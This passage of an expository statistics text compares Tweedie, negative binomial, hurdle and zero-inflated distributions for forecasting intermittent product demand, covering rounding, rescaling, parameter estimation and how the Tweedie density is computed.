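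When the power ρ is very close to 1, the density can have more than two peaks. Order sizes then hardly vary, so totals cluster around the size of one order, two orders and so on. Dunn and Smyth plot the density for a mean of 1 and a dispersion of 0.1. At ρ = 1.02 it has peaks near multiples of 0.1, which have merged into one at ρ = 1.05. Dunn and Smyth suggest ρ > 1.2 as a cautious condition for avoiding multiple peaks among the positive amounts.

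### Whole units and continuous amounts

The Poisson is the only count distribution in the Tweedie family, as *Discriminating between and within (semi)continuous classes of both Tweedie and geometric Tweedie* (2020) notes. For ρ between 1 and 2, the probability of selling exactly one unit, or exactly two, is zero. In the running example, the density at y = 1 is 0.122, but this is a probability per unit of demand, not the probability of selling one unit.

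Damato and colleagues suggest adapting the distribution to counts by rounding. Rounding simulated totals to the nearest whole number is equivalent to integrating the density over unit intervals. The integral from 0.5 to 1.5 gives the probability of selling one unit, which is again 0.122, so the density was a good approximation there. The probability of zero changes much more, from 0.301 to 0.371, because it now includes every positive total below 0.5. The mean stays very close to 3. Rounding up instead would keep the probability of zero at 0.301 but raise the mean to about 3.36.

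How much rounding increases the zero mass depends on the power. At ρ = 1.2, orders smaller than half a unit are so rare that the zero mass stays at 47%. At ρ = 1.8, it rises from 5% to 31%, so most of the zeros in the rounded forecast come from weeks with tiny positive totals. A forecaster who used e^(−λ) as the zero mass at this higher power would greatly underestimate how often the model predicts an empty week after rounding.

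Integration also matters when software compares the Tweedie with a true count distribution. In the example, the zero mass and the densities at 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to only about 0.93, so they do not form a probability distribution over counts. Densities also depend on the unit of measurement. If a wholesaler records demand in cases of twelve instead of bottles, the density at the same amount becomes twelve times as high. One method in *fable.intermittent* picks the best-fitting of five distributions for each series. To make the comparison fair, Damato and colleagues integrate the Tweedie density from y − 1/2 to y + 1/2.

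Treating counts as continuous also makes the power harder to estimate. With whole-number data, the likelihood grows without limit as ρ and φ both approach 1, because the density then concentrates at the whole numbers. Dunn and Smyth call this a spurious peak.

None of this arises for cheese cut to order, because any positive weight is possible and a week without sales is exactly zero. Revenue is a less clear case. A shop's takings across many products and discounts are close to continuous. But if one product always sells at £4, its weekly revenue is four times the unit count, so the Tweedie is as much an approximation for the revenue as for the count.

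### Changing the units

Multiplying every total by a positive constant c leaves the distribution in the Tweedie family. The number of orders does not change, and each order size is multiplied by c, which gives another gamma variable with the same shape. The new mean is cμ, and the new variance is

c²φμ^ρ = (c^(2−ρ)φ)(cμ)^ρ.

The power therefore stays the same and the dispersion becomes c^(2−ρ)φ. If the product in the running example sells for £4, its weekly revenue has mean 12, dispersion 5.77 and variance 240. The power is still 1.5 and the zero mass 0.301. Measured in cases of twelve, weekly demand has mean 0.25 and dispersion 0.83, with the same zero mass.

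Dunn and Smyth note that Tweedie models are the only exponential dispersion models in which a rescaled variable stays in the same family. Staying in the family requires that multiplying the mean by c multiplies the variance function by a factor that depends only on c. The only smooth functions that behave this way are powers.

Unlike with the negative binomial, a forecaster can therefore fit the model to a rescaled series and multiply the forecasts back afterwards. Damato and colleagues divided each series by its median positive demand before fitting a Tweedie model whose mean followed a Gaussian process, a smooth random curve over time. On the online-retail data, rescaling reduced the scaled quantile loss at the 99% level from 3.39 to 2.98. On the Walmart data, where quantities are mostly small, it made little difference (1.17 without rescaling, 1.16 with it). Rescaling does not change what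 the distribution can represent, so the improvement must come from the fitting. Damato and colleagues report that, without rescaling, numerical problems kept the estimated mean from rising above a certain level, which hurt the forecasts when demand was high.

As with the negative binomial, the total over independent weeks with the same parameters stays in the same family. In the running example, the four-week total is Tweedie with the same power and a dispersion of 1.44. Totals over different products are usually not Tweedie, because independent Tweedie variables with the same power add up to a Tweedie only if their gamma sizes have the same rate.

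## Zeros and large values at the same mean and variance

A mean of 3 and a variance of 15 determine both parameters of the negative binomial but not the Tweedie's power ρ. Changing ρ while holding the mean and variance fixed changes how much of the variance comes from weeks with zero demand and how much from weeks with large demand.

### What the power can change

Because φ is the variance divided by μ^ρ, the Tweedie's expected number of orders becomes

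λ = μ^(2−ρ) / (φ(2 − ρ)) = μ² / (variance × (2 − ρ)).

In the running example, the expected number of orders per week is 0.6/(2 − ρ). A higher power ρ means more frequent orders, so the probability of a week with no demand falls from 0.47 at ρ = 1.2 to 0.30 at 1.5 and 0.05 at 1.8.

The power also changes the skewness, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. For a Poisson number of orders, the average cubed deviation of the total is λ times the average cubed order size. With gamma sizes this is λα(α + 1)(α + 2)/β³. Dividing by the variance, λα(α + 1)/β², leaves (α + 2)/β, which equals ρ × variance/μ. The skewness is therefore

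ρ × (standard deviation / mean),

or the power times the coefficient of variation. That coefficient is 3.87/3 = 1.29 in the example. For the negative binomial, the skewness is (2 − *p*) times the coefficient of variation. With *p* = 0.2 the multiplier is 1.8, so its skewness equals that of a Tweedie with ρ = 1.8.

| Mean 3, variance 15 | Negative binomial | Tweedie, ρ = 1.2 | Tweedie, ρ = 1.5 | Tweedie, ρ = 1.8 |
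|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero mass | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Zero mass after rounding to whole units | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Skewness (before rounding) | 2.32 | 1.55 | 1.94 | 2.32 |
| 99% quantile, in whole units | 18 | 16 | 17 | 18 |

At equal mean, variance and zero mass, the negative binomial is always more skewed than the Tweedie. The zero masses are equal when 2 − ρ = (1 − *p*)/(−ln *p*). Because −ln *p* is always smaller than (1 − *p*)/*p*, this ρ is always below 2 − *p*, the power at which the two distributions would be equally skewed. In the example, the zero masses match at ρ = 1.5, and the negative binomial predicts 30 or more sales in about one week in 1,600, compared with about one in 4,100 for the Tweedie.

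Damato and colleagues describe the Tweedie density as "both zero-inflated and heavy tailed". It has more zeros and a longer tail than a Poisson of the same mean, but compared with a negative binomial of the same mean and variance, it can have more zeros or a longer tail, but not both. In the example, it has more exact zeros if ρ is below 1.5, more skewness if ρ is above 1.8, and neither between those values.

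Rounding the Tweedie for products that sell in whole units changes the comparison. With ρ = 1.8, the rounded Tweedie gives a 31% chance of no sales and an 18% chance of one sale, against 30% and 18% for the negative binomial, and both have a 99% quantile of 18, so the two forecasts are practically the same for a shop. Lower powers add zeros and shorten the tail. Higher powers can't remove many more zeros, because about 27% of the rounded totals are zero even as ρ approaches 2. For count data, the extra parameter ρ is therefore mainly useful for products with more weeks without sales than a negative binomial allows.

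The Tweedie's zero mass also has an upper limit of about 55%, which it approaches as ρ approaches 1 and λ approaches 0.6. No distribution with mean 3 and variance 15 can have more than 62.5% zeros, so the Tweedie covers most of the possible range. With ρ = 1.13, it can match the share of zeros in the twelve-week series, which had no sales in half its weeks. The negative binomial can match that share only by raising the variance to about 35, which moves its 99% quantile from 18 to about 28.

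### When the mean doubles

Two distributions that match at a mean of 3 can differ at a mean of 6, depending on which parameters the model holds fixed. The table extends the earlier comparison of fixed *p* and fixed *r* to the Tweedie, with φ and ρ fixed, and to the Poisson. The Poisson starts from the same mean, but with a variance of 3.

| | Poisson | Negative binomial, *p* fixed | Tweedie, ρ = 1.5 | Negative binomial, *r* fixed |
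|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero mass at mean 3 | 0.050 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Zero mass at mean 6 | 0.0025 | 0.089 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Zero mass at mean 30 | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.000006 | 0.022 | 0.062 |
| 99% quantile at mean 6 | 12 | 25 | 28 | 34 |

With *p* fixed, the negative binomial's zero mass is e^(−0.402μ), the same as for a Poisson with two fifths of the mean, so doubling the mean squares the zero mass. The Tweedie's zero mass is e^(−0.693√μ), which falls more slowly as the mean grows, and the negative binomial's falls more slowly still with *r* fixed. At a mean of 30 units a week, a week with no sales would occur about once in three thousand years under the negative binomial with *p* fixed, but about three times a year with *r* fixed.

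At a mean of 3, the Tweedie's 99% quantile is one unit below the negative binomial's, but at a mean of 6 it is three units above that of the negative binomial with *p* fixed. In the Gaussian-process models of Damato and colleagues, the negative binomial has a fixed *p* for each series and the Tweedie has a fixed φ and ρ. If the Tweedie forecasts high quantiles better in these models, the reason may be that its variance grows faster with the mean, rather than that its tail has a better shape.

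A botanical dataset shows how much the choice of fixed parameter can affect the fit to the zeros. Haslett, Parnell and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling excess zeros in count data*, used counts of roots on 270 apple shoots grown under eight combinations of light and growth hormone. No roots grew on 23.7% of the shoots, but this share differed greatly between light conditions. They fitted negative binomials with a separate mean for each combination and one dispersion parameter, either *r* or *p*, shared by all eight. With *r* fixed, the model reproduced the eight means exactly but fitted the shares of zeros poorly. With *p* fixed, it fitted the zeros better but no longer reproduced the means. They do not conclude that either version is better in general, and a demand series could favour either.

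### Two tails that shrink almost exponentially

For large counts, each further unit multiplies the negative binomial's probability by almost 1 − *p*, or 0.8 in the example. The Tweedie behaves similarly because its density is e^(−βy) times a sum over the possible numbers of orders, and the logarithm of that sum grows only like y^(2−ρ). Since 2 − ρ is below 1, the factor e^(−βy) eventually dominates. With ρ = 1.5, β is 0.4, so each further unit eventually multiplies the density by 0.67. Between 20 and 60 units, a range that might still matter to a shop, raising the level by one unit multiplies the Tweedie's probability of exceeding it by about 0.73 to 0.75.

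Neither distribution fits the caterer's occasional orders of 60 units. The Tweedie with ρ = 1.5 gives a week with 60 or more sales a probability of about 1 in 50 million, lower than the negative binomial's 1 in 1.5 million. A power-law tail would shrink much more slowly, because each doubling of a spike's size would divide its probability by about the same number.

The beta-negative binomial is a count distribution with such a tail. Gorgi (2019), in *BNB autoregressions for modeling integer-valued time series with extreme observations*, builds it by letting the success probability *p* of a negative binomial vary at random according to a beta distribution, which lives between 0 and 1. Averaging over *p* gives

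P(Y = y) = [Γ(y + r) / (Γ(r) y!)] × B(τ + r, b + y) / B(τ, b), with b = (τ − 1)μ/r.

Here B is the beta function, B(u, v) = Γ(u)Γ(v)/Γ(u + v), and τ is the tail parameter, which Gorgi writes as α. For large y, the probability is proportional to y^(−τ−1). The mean exists only if τ is above 1 and the variance only if τ is above 2. As τ goes to infinity, the distribution approaches an ordinary negative binomial.

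With τ = 5 and *r* = 2, the beta-negative binomial has the same mean (3), variance (15) and 99% quantile (18) as the negative binomial. Yet it gives a week with 60 or more sales a probability of 1 in 9,200, about 160 times the negative binomial's. A score at the 99% level could hardly distinguish the two models, although they give very different probabilities for a week like the caterer's. The longer tail also lowers the probability of zero sales from 30% to 23%, because a few very large weeks account for variance that would otherwise come from empty ones.

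Gorgi tested the distribution on police reports of narcotics trafficking in Sydney rather than on sales. De Rezende and colleagues regard Gorgi's model as a more flexible version of their M5 entry, with one extra parameter for extreme events. That parameter is hard to estimate for a single product, since two years of weekly data contain about 100 observations and perhaps one real spike. It would probably have to be estimated from many products together.

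### Hurdle and zero-inflated models

Unlike the negative binomial, hurdle and zero-inflated models have a parameter for the zeros. Both start from an ordinary count distribution with probabilities f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on.

A zero-inflated model adds a chance ω that the count is zero regardless of f:

P(Y = 0) = ω + (1 − ω)f(0)

P(Y = y) = (1 − ω)f(y), for y = 1, 2, 3, …

Its zeros have two sources. Some weeks could not have had sales, and others could have had sales but happened not to.

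A hurdle model gives zeros a single source. Demand occurs with probability π, and its size then follows f with zero excluded:

P(Y = 0) = 1 − π

P(Y = y) = π f(y) / (1 − f(0)), for y = 1, 2, 3, …

This can produce fewer zeros than f as well as more. With ω between 0 and 1, zero inflation can only add them.

Damato and colleagues use a variant called the hurdle-shifted negative binomial in their neural networks. Instead of excluding zero, it adds one unit to a negative binomial count:

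P(Y = 0) = 1 − π

P(Y = y) = π f(y − 1), for y = 1, 2, 3, …

The shift avoids dividing by 1 − f(0), which is close to zero when f has a very small mean. The probability of demand depends only on π, and the sizes depend only on *r* and *p*. In the Tweedie, μ, φ and ρ all affect both the probability and the sizes.

The hurdle-shifted version can match the twelve-week series exactly. Half the weeks have demand, so π = 0.5. Positive demand has mean 6 and variance 12, so the count before the shift must have mean 5 and variance 12, which gives *p* = 0.42 and *r* = 3.57. The distribution has one peak at zero and another at four units. The table below compares it with other count distributions that have the same mean and variance.

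| Mean 3, variance 15 | Zero mass | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-negative binomial, τ = 5 | 23% | 18 |
| Negative binomial | 30% | 18 |
| Hurdle-shifted negative binomial | 50% | 15 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 57% | 13 |

In this table, the distributions with more zeros have lower 99% quantiles. Empty weeks account for much of their variance, so the positive counts can stay closer together. In the zero-inflated Poisson, they cluster around 7 units. Adding a zero component to a model while keeping the variance the same should therefore lower the safety stock at the 99% level, even though the series looks more irregular.

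Modelling zeros separately also helps with the product that sells nothing in half of all weeks and about six units in most others. A hurdle model can put nearly all positive demand around six, whereas the Tweedie must also allow for weeks with two orders of that size.

When demand changes over time, the extra parameter makes the model harder to specify, because it needs a rule for the zeros as well as for the mean. If π stays constant, a busy December week has the same chance of being empty as a quiet February week. If π and the sizes vary independently, the model omits any link between them, and Damato and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the intervals between demands are correlated with their sizes. The Tweedie and the negative binomial need no extra rule, because zeros become rarer under both whenever the mean rises.

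Bonat, Jørgensen and colleagues (2016), in *Extended Poisson-Tweedie*, add zeros to a count distribution without a separate component by giving a Poisson count a rate that follows a Tweedie distribution. The count's variance is μ + φμ^ρ, and a power ρ of 2 gives the negative binomial, whose rate follows a gamma distribution. When the power is between 1 and 2, the rate is zero in some weeks. At ρ = 1.5, with mean 3 and variance 15, the rate is zero in 22% of weeks and sales are zero in 37%. This case is also a Poisson number of orders with geometric sizes, averaging one order a week and three units per order. Powers above 2 give heavier tails, so Bonat and colleagues call the negative binomial a critical point between zero inflation and heavy tails. Except at a power of 2, the integral for the probabilities has no closed form, so the distribution is less convenient for forecasting software.

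### When the zeros need a separate part

A separate zero part makes most sense when some zeros come from a process unrelated to how much customers want. *Why do zeroes happen?* (2025) attributes zeros in recorded sales either to natural variation in demand or to anomalies such as stock-outs and recording errors, and warns that handling these zeros incorrectly can lead a forecaster to choose the wrong method.

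Stock-outs are the most common case in shops, and a constant ω describes them badly. In *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a dataset of fresh-food sales that records when products ran out, deeper discounts increased stock-outs because demand rose beyond the available stock. Rain increased them by moving customers from shops to online orders. Hot weather increased stock-outs of frozen food but reduced those of meat, poultry and eggs. Some recorded zeros therefore occur when demand is unusually high, and a model that learns from them would wrongly lower its forecast at those times.

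If the shop knows when it ran out, it has a better option than zero inflation. Gudavadze treats a sold-out period as a lower bound on demand. If the shop sold all C units it had, the likelihood uses P(Y ≥ C) instead of P(Y = C). A shelf that was empty all week has C = 0, and P(Y ≥ 0) is 1 under any model, so that week has no effect on the estimates. A zero-inflated model is a fallback for shops without stock records. It is also reasonable if the aim is to forecast recorded sales, as in the M5 competition, where a future stock-out counts as a genuine zero.

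Delisting needs a different treatment because its zeros come in a row. In the running example, if weeks are independent, the probability of ten empty weeks in a row is about 1 in 175,000. Such a run is strong evidence that the product has been delisted, while ten empty weeks scattered through the year are ordinary. A model with a constant ω can't distinguish the two cases because it draws each week's extra zero independently. The model needs a probability of demand that can fall towards zero and stay there.

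Customers can also cause a product to have periods with no demand. For example, a wholesaler might supply school canteens that place no orders during holidays. If the forecaster knows the holiday dates, the model should include them, and the remaining zeros may need no special treatment. A hidden zero state is useful only when nobody knows in advance which weeks the customers will be closed.

Extra zeros, whatever their cause, are easiest to detect in periods when expected demand is high. Adding a 5% chance of an extra zero to a negative binomial with *p* = 0.2 and a mean of 0.3 units a week raises the zero mass from 88.6% to 89.2%, a difference no realistic sample could detect. At a mean of 30, the zero mass rises from almost nothing to 5%. *Modelling excess zeros in count data* explains that without observations at very large means, the different ways of adding zeros are impossible to tell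 apart, and even a plain overdispersed model is difficult to rule out. Most slow-moving products never provide such observations.

### Whether overdispersion is enough

The ecologist David Warton argued in 2005 that many zeros need not mean zero inflation. He compared models on 1,672 count variables from 20 datasets of species abundance. According to Haslett and colleagues, Warton found little or no evidence that the excess zeros needed explicit modelling. On average, the negative binomial with *r* fixed had a better Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, than the zero-inflated Poisson or the zero-inflated negative binomial. Warton thought the counts probably came from negative binomials with small means, which produce many zeros by themselves.

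Haslett and colleagues report no explicit rebuttal of Warton, but they list studies that reached other conclusions. Welsh and colleagues (1996) and Hall (2000) preferred to model zeros separately rather than through overdispersion. Jansakul and Hinde (2008) combined the two approaches in a zero-inflated negative binomial.

*Modelling excess zeros in count data* also gives a reason why the negative binomial can do well in such comparisons even when zero inflation is real. Suppose we fit a negative binomial to data from a zero-inflated Poisson. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, then compromises between the observed variance and the observed share of zeros. The fitted variance is too large, the fitted share of zeros is closer to the data than the variance alone would imply, and the upper tail is too long. If the positive counts are also overdispersed,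 as they often are, the negative binomial can fit well enough to score best on an information criterion. The long tail may hardly matter to an ecologist interested in average abundance, but it would leave a shop that stocks to the 99% quantile with unsold units. Warton's result is therefore weaker evidence for stock control than its 1,672 variables suggest.

Ziel examined the same question on the M5 data by fitting a Poisson and a negative binomial by maximum likelihood and comparing the fitted and observed shares of zeros across 30,490 series. The data had far more zeros than the fitted Poisson distributions implied. The negative binomial came much closer, and Ziel concluded that overdispersion explains a large part of the zero sales.

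Ziel writes that the negative binomial fits still have slightly more zeros than the data, and suggests that this could indicate either zero inflation or "higher moment effects". But zero inflation would normally leave the fitted negative binomial with too few zeros, because maximum likelihood only partly adjusts the fit to the extra zeros in the data. The result as Ziel describes it is therefore evidence against zero inflation in the typical M5 series, though individual products may still have it.

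A tail longer than the negative binomial's would better explain the error described above. The beta-negative binomial with mean 3 and variance 15 gives zero a probability of 23%, whereas a negative binomial with the same mean and variance gives it 30%. Fitting the negative binomial by maximum likelihood would probably reduce this excess of zeros but not remove it. Ziel lists the beta-negative binomial as a candidate for higher-moment effects and the zero-inflated negative binomial for extra zeros, but included neither in his forecasting comparison.

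The competition provides little evidence about zero inflation. Ziel found only one team that reported using a zero-inflated distribution. It used a zero-inflated Poisson and came seventh in the track for probabilistic forecasts. De Rezende and colleagues used a negative binomial without zero inflation and came sixth in that track overall, and first for individual products in individual stores. The two entries differed in much more than their treatment of zeros.

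A forecaster can check a particular set of products more directly. *Modelling excess zeros in count data* suggests regressing an indicator of whether each observation was zero on the fitted model's predicted probability of zero. A simple version groups the observations by that probability. Among weeks that the model gave a 30% chance of no sales, about 30% should have had no sales. A higher share, especially among weeks with high predicted demand, would be a reason to add a zero part. The upper tail needs its own check, because a negative binomial can get the zeros right by making its largest forecasts too large.

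## Estimating the parameters

The running example has so far used a negative binomial with *r* = 0.75 and *p* = 0.2, which matches the mean and variance of the twelve weeks. Maximum likelihood gives *r* = 0.36 for the same weeks and raises the 99% quantile from 18 units to 25. With so little data, the estimation method can matter more than the choice between the negative binomial and the Tweedie.

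### Two estimates of *r* from the same twelve weeks

The method of moments sets the distribution's mean and variance equal to those of the data. If the series has mean m and variance s², the estimates are

p = m/s² and r = m²/(s² − m).

For the running example, these are 3/15 = 0.2 and 9/12 = 0.75. Some software divides the squared deviations by 11 instead of 12, which raises the variance to 16.4 and lowers *r* to 0.67. When s² is smaller than m, the formula gives a negative *r*, which *Growth Estimators and Confidence Intervals for the Mean* (2012) calls implausible.

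Maximum likelihood uses every count and not just two summaries. For n periods with expected demand μ_t, the log-likelihood is

ℓ = Σ_t [ Σ_j ln(1 + j/r) + y_t ln μ_t − (y_t + r) ln(1 + μ_t/r) − ln y_t! ],

where j runs from 0 to y_t − 1. If the mean is constant, its best estimate is the sample mean m, whatever *r* is. Only *r* is then left to find, and it solves

Σ_j N_j/(r + j) = n ln(1 + m/r).

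N_j is the number of periods with more than j sales. In the example, N_0 is 6, N_2 is 5 and N_11 is 1. The equation has no algebraic solution, but a computer quickly finds *r* = 0.36. A third method is to choose *r* and *p* to match the mean and the share of weeks with no sales.

| Twelve-week series, mean 3 | *r* | *p* | Variance | Zero mass | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moments | 0.75 | 0.20 | 15 | 30% | 18 |
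| Maximum likelihood | 0.36 | 0.11 | 28 | 45% | 25 |
| Mean and share of zeros | 0.28 | 0.09 | 35 | 50% | 28 |

The likelihood estimate lies between the other two because it has to fit both the six weeks with no demand and the amounts demanded in the other six.

A finite maximum-likelihood *r* exists only if the sample variance (dividing by n) is above the sample mean. The reason is easiest to see in terms of 1/*r*, which is zero for a Poisson. At that point, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to 1/*r* is

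n(s² − m)/2.

In the example, the slope is 12 × 12/2 = 72, so the fit improves as the distribution moves away from the Poisson. If s² is below m, the slope is negative and the best fit is the Poisson, with *r* infinite. This always happens when a product never sells more than one unit per period, because the variance of a series of zeros and ones is m(1 − m), which is less than m.

A single observation can determine whether the estimate of *r* is finite. Gudavadze's airline series has one request for one seat and one for two seats in nine periods. Its mean is 0.33 and its variance is 0.44, so the moment estimate of *r* is 1. If the three passengers had asked in three different periods, the mean would be the same but the variance would be 0.22, and no finite *r* would fit.

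### Why *r* is so uncertain

The twelve weeks of demand are only about twice as probable under *r* = 0.36 as under *r* = 0.75. The usual 95% likelihood interval, which includes every *r* whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, runs from 0.11 to 1.17, with corresponding variances from almost 90 down to 11. The data hardly constrain *r* because *r* mostly affects how often large counts occur, and a short series contains few of them.

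*Statistics of High-Throughput Characterization of Microbial Interactions* (2022) reviews older work on the problem. Estimation is hardest when the mean is small and *r* is large, possibly because the likelihood is nearly flat there. When a series is sparse and only mildly overdispersed, it looks much like a Poisson, and *r* = 5 and *r* = 50 give almost the same probabilities.

Maximum-likelihood estimates of *r* also tend to be too high in small samples, as Lloyd-Smith (2007) found in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*. Lloyd-Smith simulated 10,000 datasets for each combination of three means, six values of *r* and four sample sizes from 10 to 300, including a mean of 3 with *r* = 0.7, which is close to the running example. The estimates approached the true value as the samples grew. The 90% confidence intervals usually contained the true value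 less than 90% of the time, and most of the intervals that missed it were entirely above it. Overestimating *r* means underestimating the variance, so a shop relying on these estimates would more often stock too little than too much.

Lloyd-Smith also deleted some of the zeros before fitting, to imitate disease records that miss people who infect nobody. This raised the estimates of *r* further, and larger samples did not correct them. Sales databases that store only transactions have the same weakness, because weeks without sales are missing unless the analyst adds them as zeros. Removing stock-out weeks is still right, but removing in-stock weeks without sales makes demand look more regular than it is.

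Kenne Pagui, Salvan and Sartori (2020), in *Accurate inference in negative binomial regression*, counted how often estimation fails in simulated samples with mean 2 and *r* = 2, where the true variance is twice the mean. Of 10,000 samples of 20 observations, 535 still had a sample variance below the mean, and the fitting algorithm failed to converge in another 163. With 50 observations, these numbers fell to 36 and 16. Many demand series are harder to fit. A typical spare part in the RAF data has 84 months of history, but only about eight of them have any demand.

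### Pooling, priors and bias correction

Pooling estimates one *r* from many products. If 28 products like the one in the example shared the same *r*, the upper end of the 95% interval would be about 1.6 times the lower end, instead of eleven times. Ziel sorted the 3,049 products in the Walmart data into 100 clusters by features such as mean sales, standard deviation and share of zeros, and the median cluster size was 28. Pooling helps only if the products are alike, because otherwise a shared *r* would be too high for the most erratic product in a cluster and too low for the steadiest.

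A prior distribution is a softer form of pooling. It specifies which values of *r* are plausible before the analyst sees the series, and a short series moves the estimate only slightly away from them. *Bayesian Estimation of Negative Binomial Parameters with Applications to RNA-Seq Data* (2015) uses a prior for gene-activity data, where samples are often small and the likelihood estimate is unstable. An empirical-Bayes model, such as Gudavadze's, estimates the prior from the other series. Either kind of prior can give a finite estimate of *r* when the sample variance is below the mean.

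Bias correction can be done with only the product's own data. Kenne Pagui and colleagues add a small term to the likelihood equations that cancels most of the bias. One version makes the average error in 1/*r* close to zero, though the average error in *r* may still be large. Another makes overestimates and underestimates equally likely, for both *r* and 1/*r*. In the simulation with 20 observations, among samples whose variance was above the mean, the first version failed to converge in two and the second converged in all. On 18 counts from a laboratory test for mutations, maximum likelihood gave *r* = 20, and the two corrected versions gave 15 and 14.

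*On the Properties of Simulation-based Estimators in High Dimensions* (2018) corrects the same bias by searching for parameters whose simulated datasets produce, on average, the same uncorrected estimate as the real data. None of these corrections adds information about large orders, so a wide interval like the one for the twelve weeks stays wide.

Software should estimate 1/*r* rather than *r*, whichever method it uses. According to Lloyd-Smith, 1/*r* goes smoothly to zero for Poisson-like data, where *r* jumps to infinity, and estimates of 1/*r* have more symmetric sampling errors.

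### Adding explanatory variables

A regression model lets the mean depend on variables such as price, weekday or promotions, usually through ln μ_t = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …. The logarithm keeps the mean positive and makes each effect a percentage change.

When *r* is the same in every period, errors in the estimated *r* and in the coefficients are uncorrelated in large samples. Software can therefore alternate between updating the coefficients by weighted least squares and updating *r*. For the same reason, a poor estimate of *r* mainly affects the forecast quantiles and has a limited effect on the mean. If the model instead keeps *p* the same in every period, the two estimation problems no longer separate in this way.

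The assumed variance determines how much each period influences the coefficients. With a logarithmic link, the weight of a period is its squared mean divided by its variance. Under a Poisson likelihood, a week with expected sales of 30 therefore counts ten times as much as a week with expected sales of 3. It counts 3.2 times as much under a Tweedie with ρ = 1.5, and only 1.2 times as much under a negative binomial with *r* = 0.75. Two models with the same explanatory variables can forecast different means for the same product because the coefficients of one depend mostly on the busiest weeks.

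Moments also work once a model has produced the means μ_t. *Scalable, fast and accurate differential gene expression testing from millions of cells* uses the formula

1/r = [Σ(y_t − μ_t)² − Σμ_t] / Σμ_t²

and truncates it to positive values. With a constant mean of 3, it gives the familiar 0.75. It needs no iterative search, which matters with very many series, but it is less efficient than maximum likelihood in small samples.

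The second parameter can have its own explanatory variables. Ziel modelled both parameters of the negative binomial with the same list of about 80 variables for a typical cluster, including past sales, weekdays, products and stores. Ziel warns that such a model overfits the variance more easily than the mean, because the variance measures deviations from the mean, so errors in the mean affect it too. A lasso penalty, which shrinks weak coefficients to exactly zero, limited this overfitting. With a logarithmic link, a moderately large error on the log scale can also become an enormous variance after exponentiation. Ziel mentions an alternative link that is logarithmic up to 1 and linear above it.

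### The Tweedie's moments

The mean and variance determine the Tweedie's μ and φ only after the forecaster has chosen ρ. Estimating ρ from moments requires a third quantity, such as the share of zeros, or several groups with different means. If one product has mean 3 and variance 15 and a similar one has mean 12 and variance 120, the second has four times the mean and eight times the variance, which gives ρ = ln 8/ln 4 = 1.5. This assumes that the first product would behave like the second if its demand grew, which may be wrong.

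Prak, Teunter and colleagues (2021), in *Robust compound Poisson parameter estimation for inventory control*, studied demand from a Poisson number of orders with exponential sizes, which is the Tweedie with ρ = 1.5. They found that the standard moment estimates were severely biased in short histories and that maximum likelihood did better. Their own method estimates the order rate from the share of periods with no sales. In the running example, that share is one half, so the estimated rate is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 orders per week. Dividing the mean weekly demand of 3 units by 0.69 gives an average order of 4.3 units. The standard moment estimates were 1.2 orders per week and 2.5 units per order. The new method was more accurate than both alternatives in their tests, and it did not depend on the assumed distribution of order sizes. However, it requires that periods recorded as zero really had no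 demand, and it fails for a product that sells in every period.

Prak and colleagues also warn against confusing orders with periods that have sales. In the example, half the weeks have sales, averaging 6 units, but some of those weeks probably contain two or more orders. When the true rate is one order per period, treating each period with sales as one order underestimates the number of orders by 37% and overestimates their size by 58%, no matter how long the history is. In one of their calculations, a shop that aimed to serve 95% of demand from stock ended up serving 98.5%, so it held more stock than it needed.

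### Summing the Tweedie density

Maximum likelihood for φ and ρ needs the full Tweedie density, which for a positive amount y is

f(y) = A(y) exp{ (1/φ) [ yμ^(1−ρ)/(1 − ρ) − μ^(2−ρ)/(2 − ρ) ] }.

The exponential is easy to compute. The difficulty is in the factor A(y):

A(y) = (1/y) Σ V_j, where V_j = z^j / (j! Γ(jα)), summing over j = 1, 2, 3, …

z = [y/(ρ − 1)]^α / [φ^(1+α)(2 − ρ)]

As before, α = (2 − ρ)/(ρ − 1) is the shape parameter of the gamma distribution for the size of one order. Each term in the sum corresponds to one possible number of orders, j, because the number that made up the total is unknown. The sum is a generalised Bessel function. For most values of ρ, it can't be written in terms of standard functions, so the density has no closed form. Since A(y) doesn't contain μ, a model that holds φ and ρ fixed and estimates only the mean can drop A(y) from the likelihood, as boosted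 trees do.

For the week with 9 sales, ρ = 1.5 and φ = 2.89 give z = 4.32, and the first five terms of the series are 4.32, 9.33, 6.72, 2.42 and 0.52. The whole series sums to 23.39. Dividing each term by this total gives the probability that the 9 sales came from that number of orders: 18% for one, 40% for two and 29% for three. The density at 9 is 0.0214.

Here a computer could start at j = 1 and stop after a few terms. That fails for other parameters, because the important terms can begin very far along the series. Dunn and Smyth therefore locate them first. They replace the factorial and gamma function with Stirling's approximation, treat j as continuous and differentiate ln V_j. The derivative falls steadily as j grows, so the terms rise to a single peak and then decline. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

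j_max = y^(2−ρ) / (φ(2 − ρ)),

which they found was always within one of the true position. For the week with 9 sales it gives 2.08, and the second term is indeed the largest.

The algorithm starts at the largest term and moves outward in both directions until the terms are smaller than the largest by a factor of e^(−37), about 10⁻¹⁶, which is roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. In the example, the sixteenth term is the first below this threshold. The omitted terms shrink faster than a geometric series, so the sum of such a series bounds the error. The algorithm also divides every term by the largest before adding them, to prevent overflow.

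With y = 1 and φ = 0.01, a power of 1.5 needs 173 terms, 1.9 needs 520 and 1.999 needs 5,442. In the last case, the largest term is the 100,000th, so a program that added only the first thousand would miss all the terms that matter. Powers near 2 are slow because orders are then so frequent and so small that thousands of different order counts could produce the same total. Demand data usually need fewer terms. Damato and colleagues list the number needed for powers up to 1.5, dispersions from 0.5 to 5 and amounts up to 10, and the highest is 40. On the M5 series, training their Gaussian-process model and producing forecasts took 2.1 seconds per series with the Tweedie and 1.2 with the negative binomial, partly because the negative binomial version more often stopped training early.

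### Fourier inversion and the saddlepoint approximation

The Tweedie's characteristic function, the average of e^(itY), does have a closed form:

exp{ λ[(1 − it/β)^(−α) − 1] }

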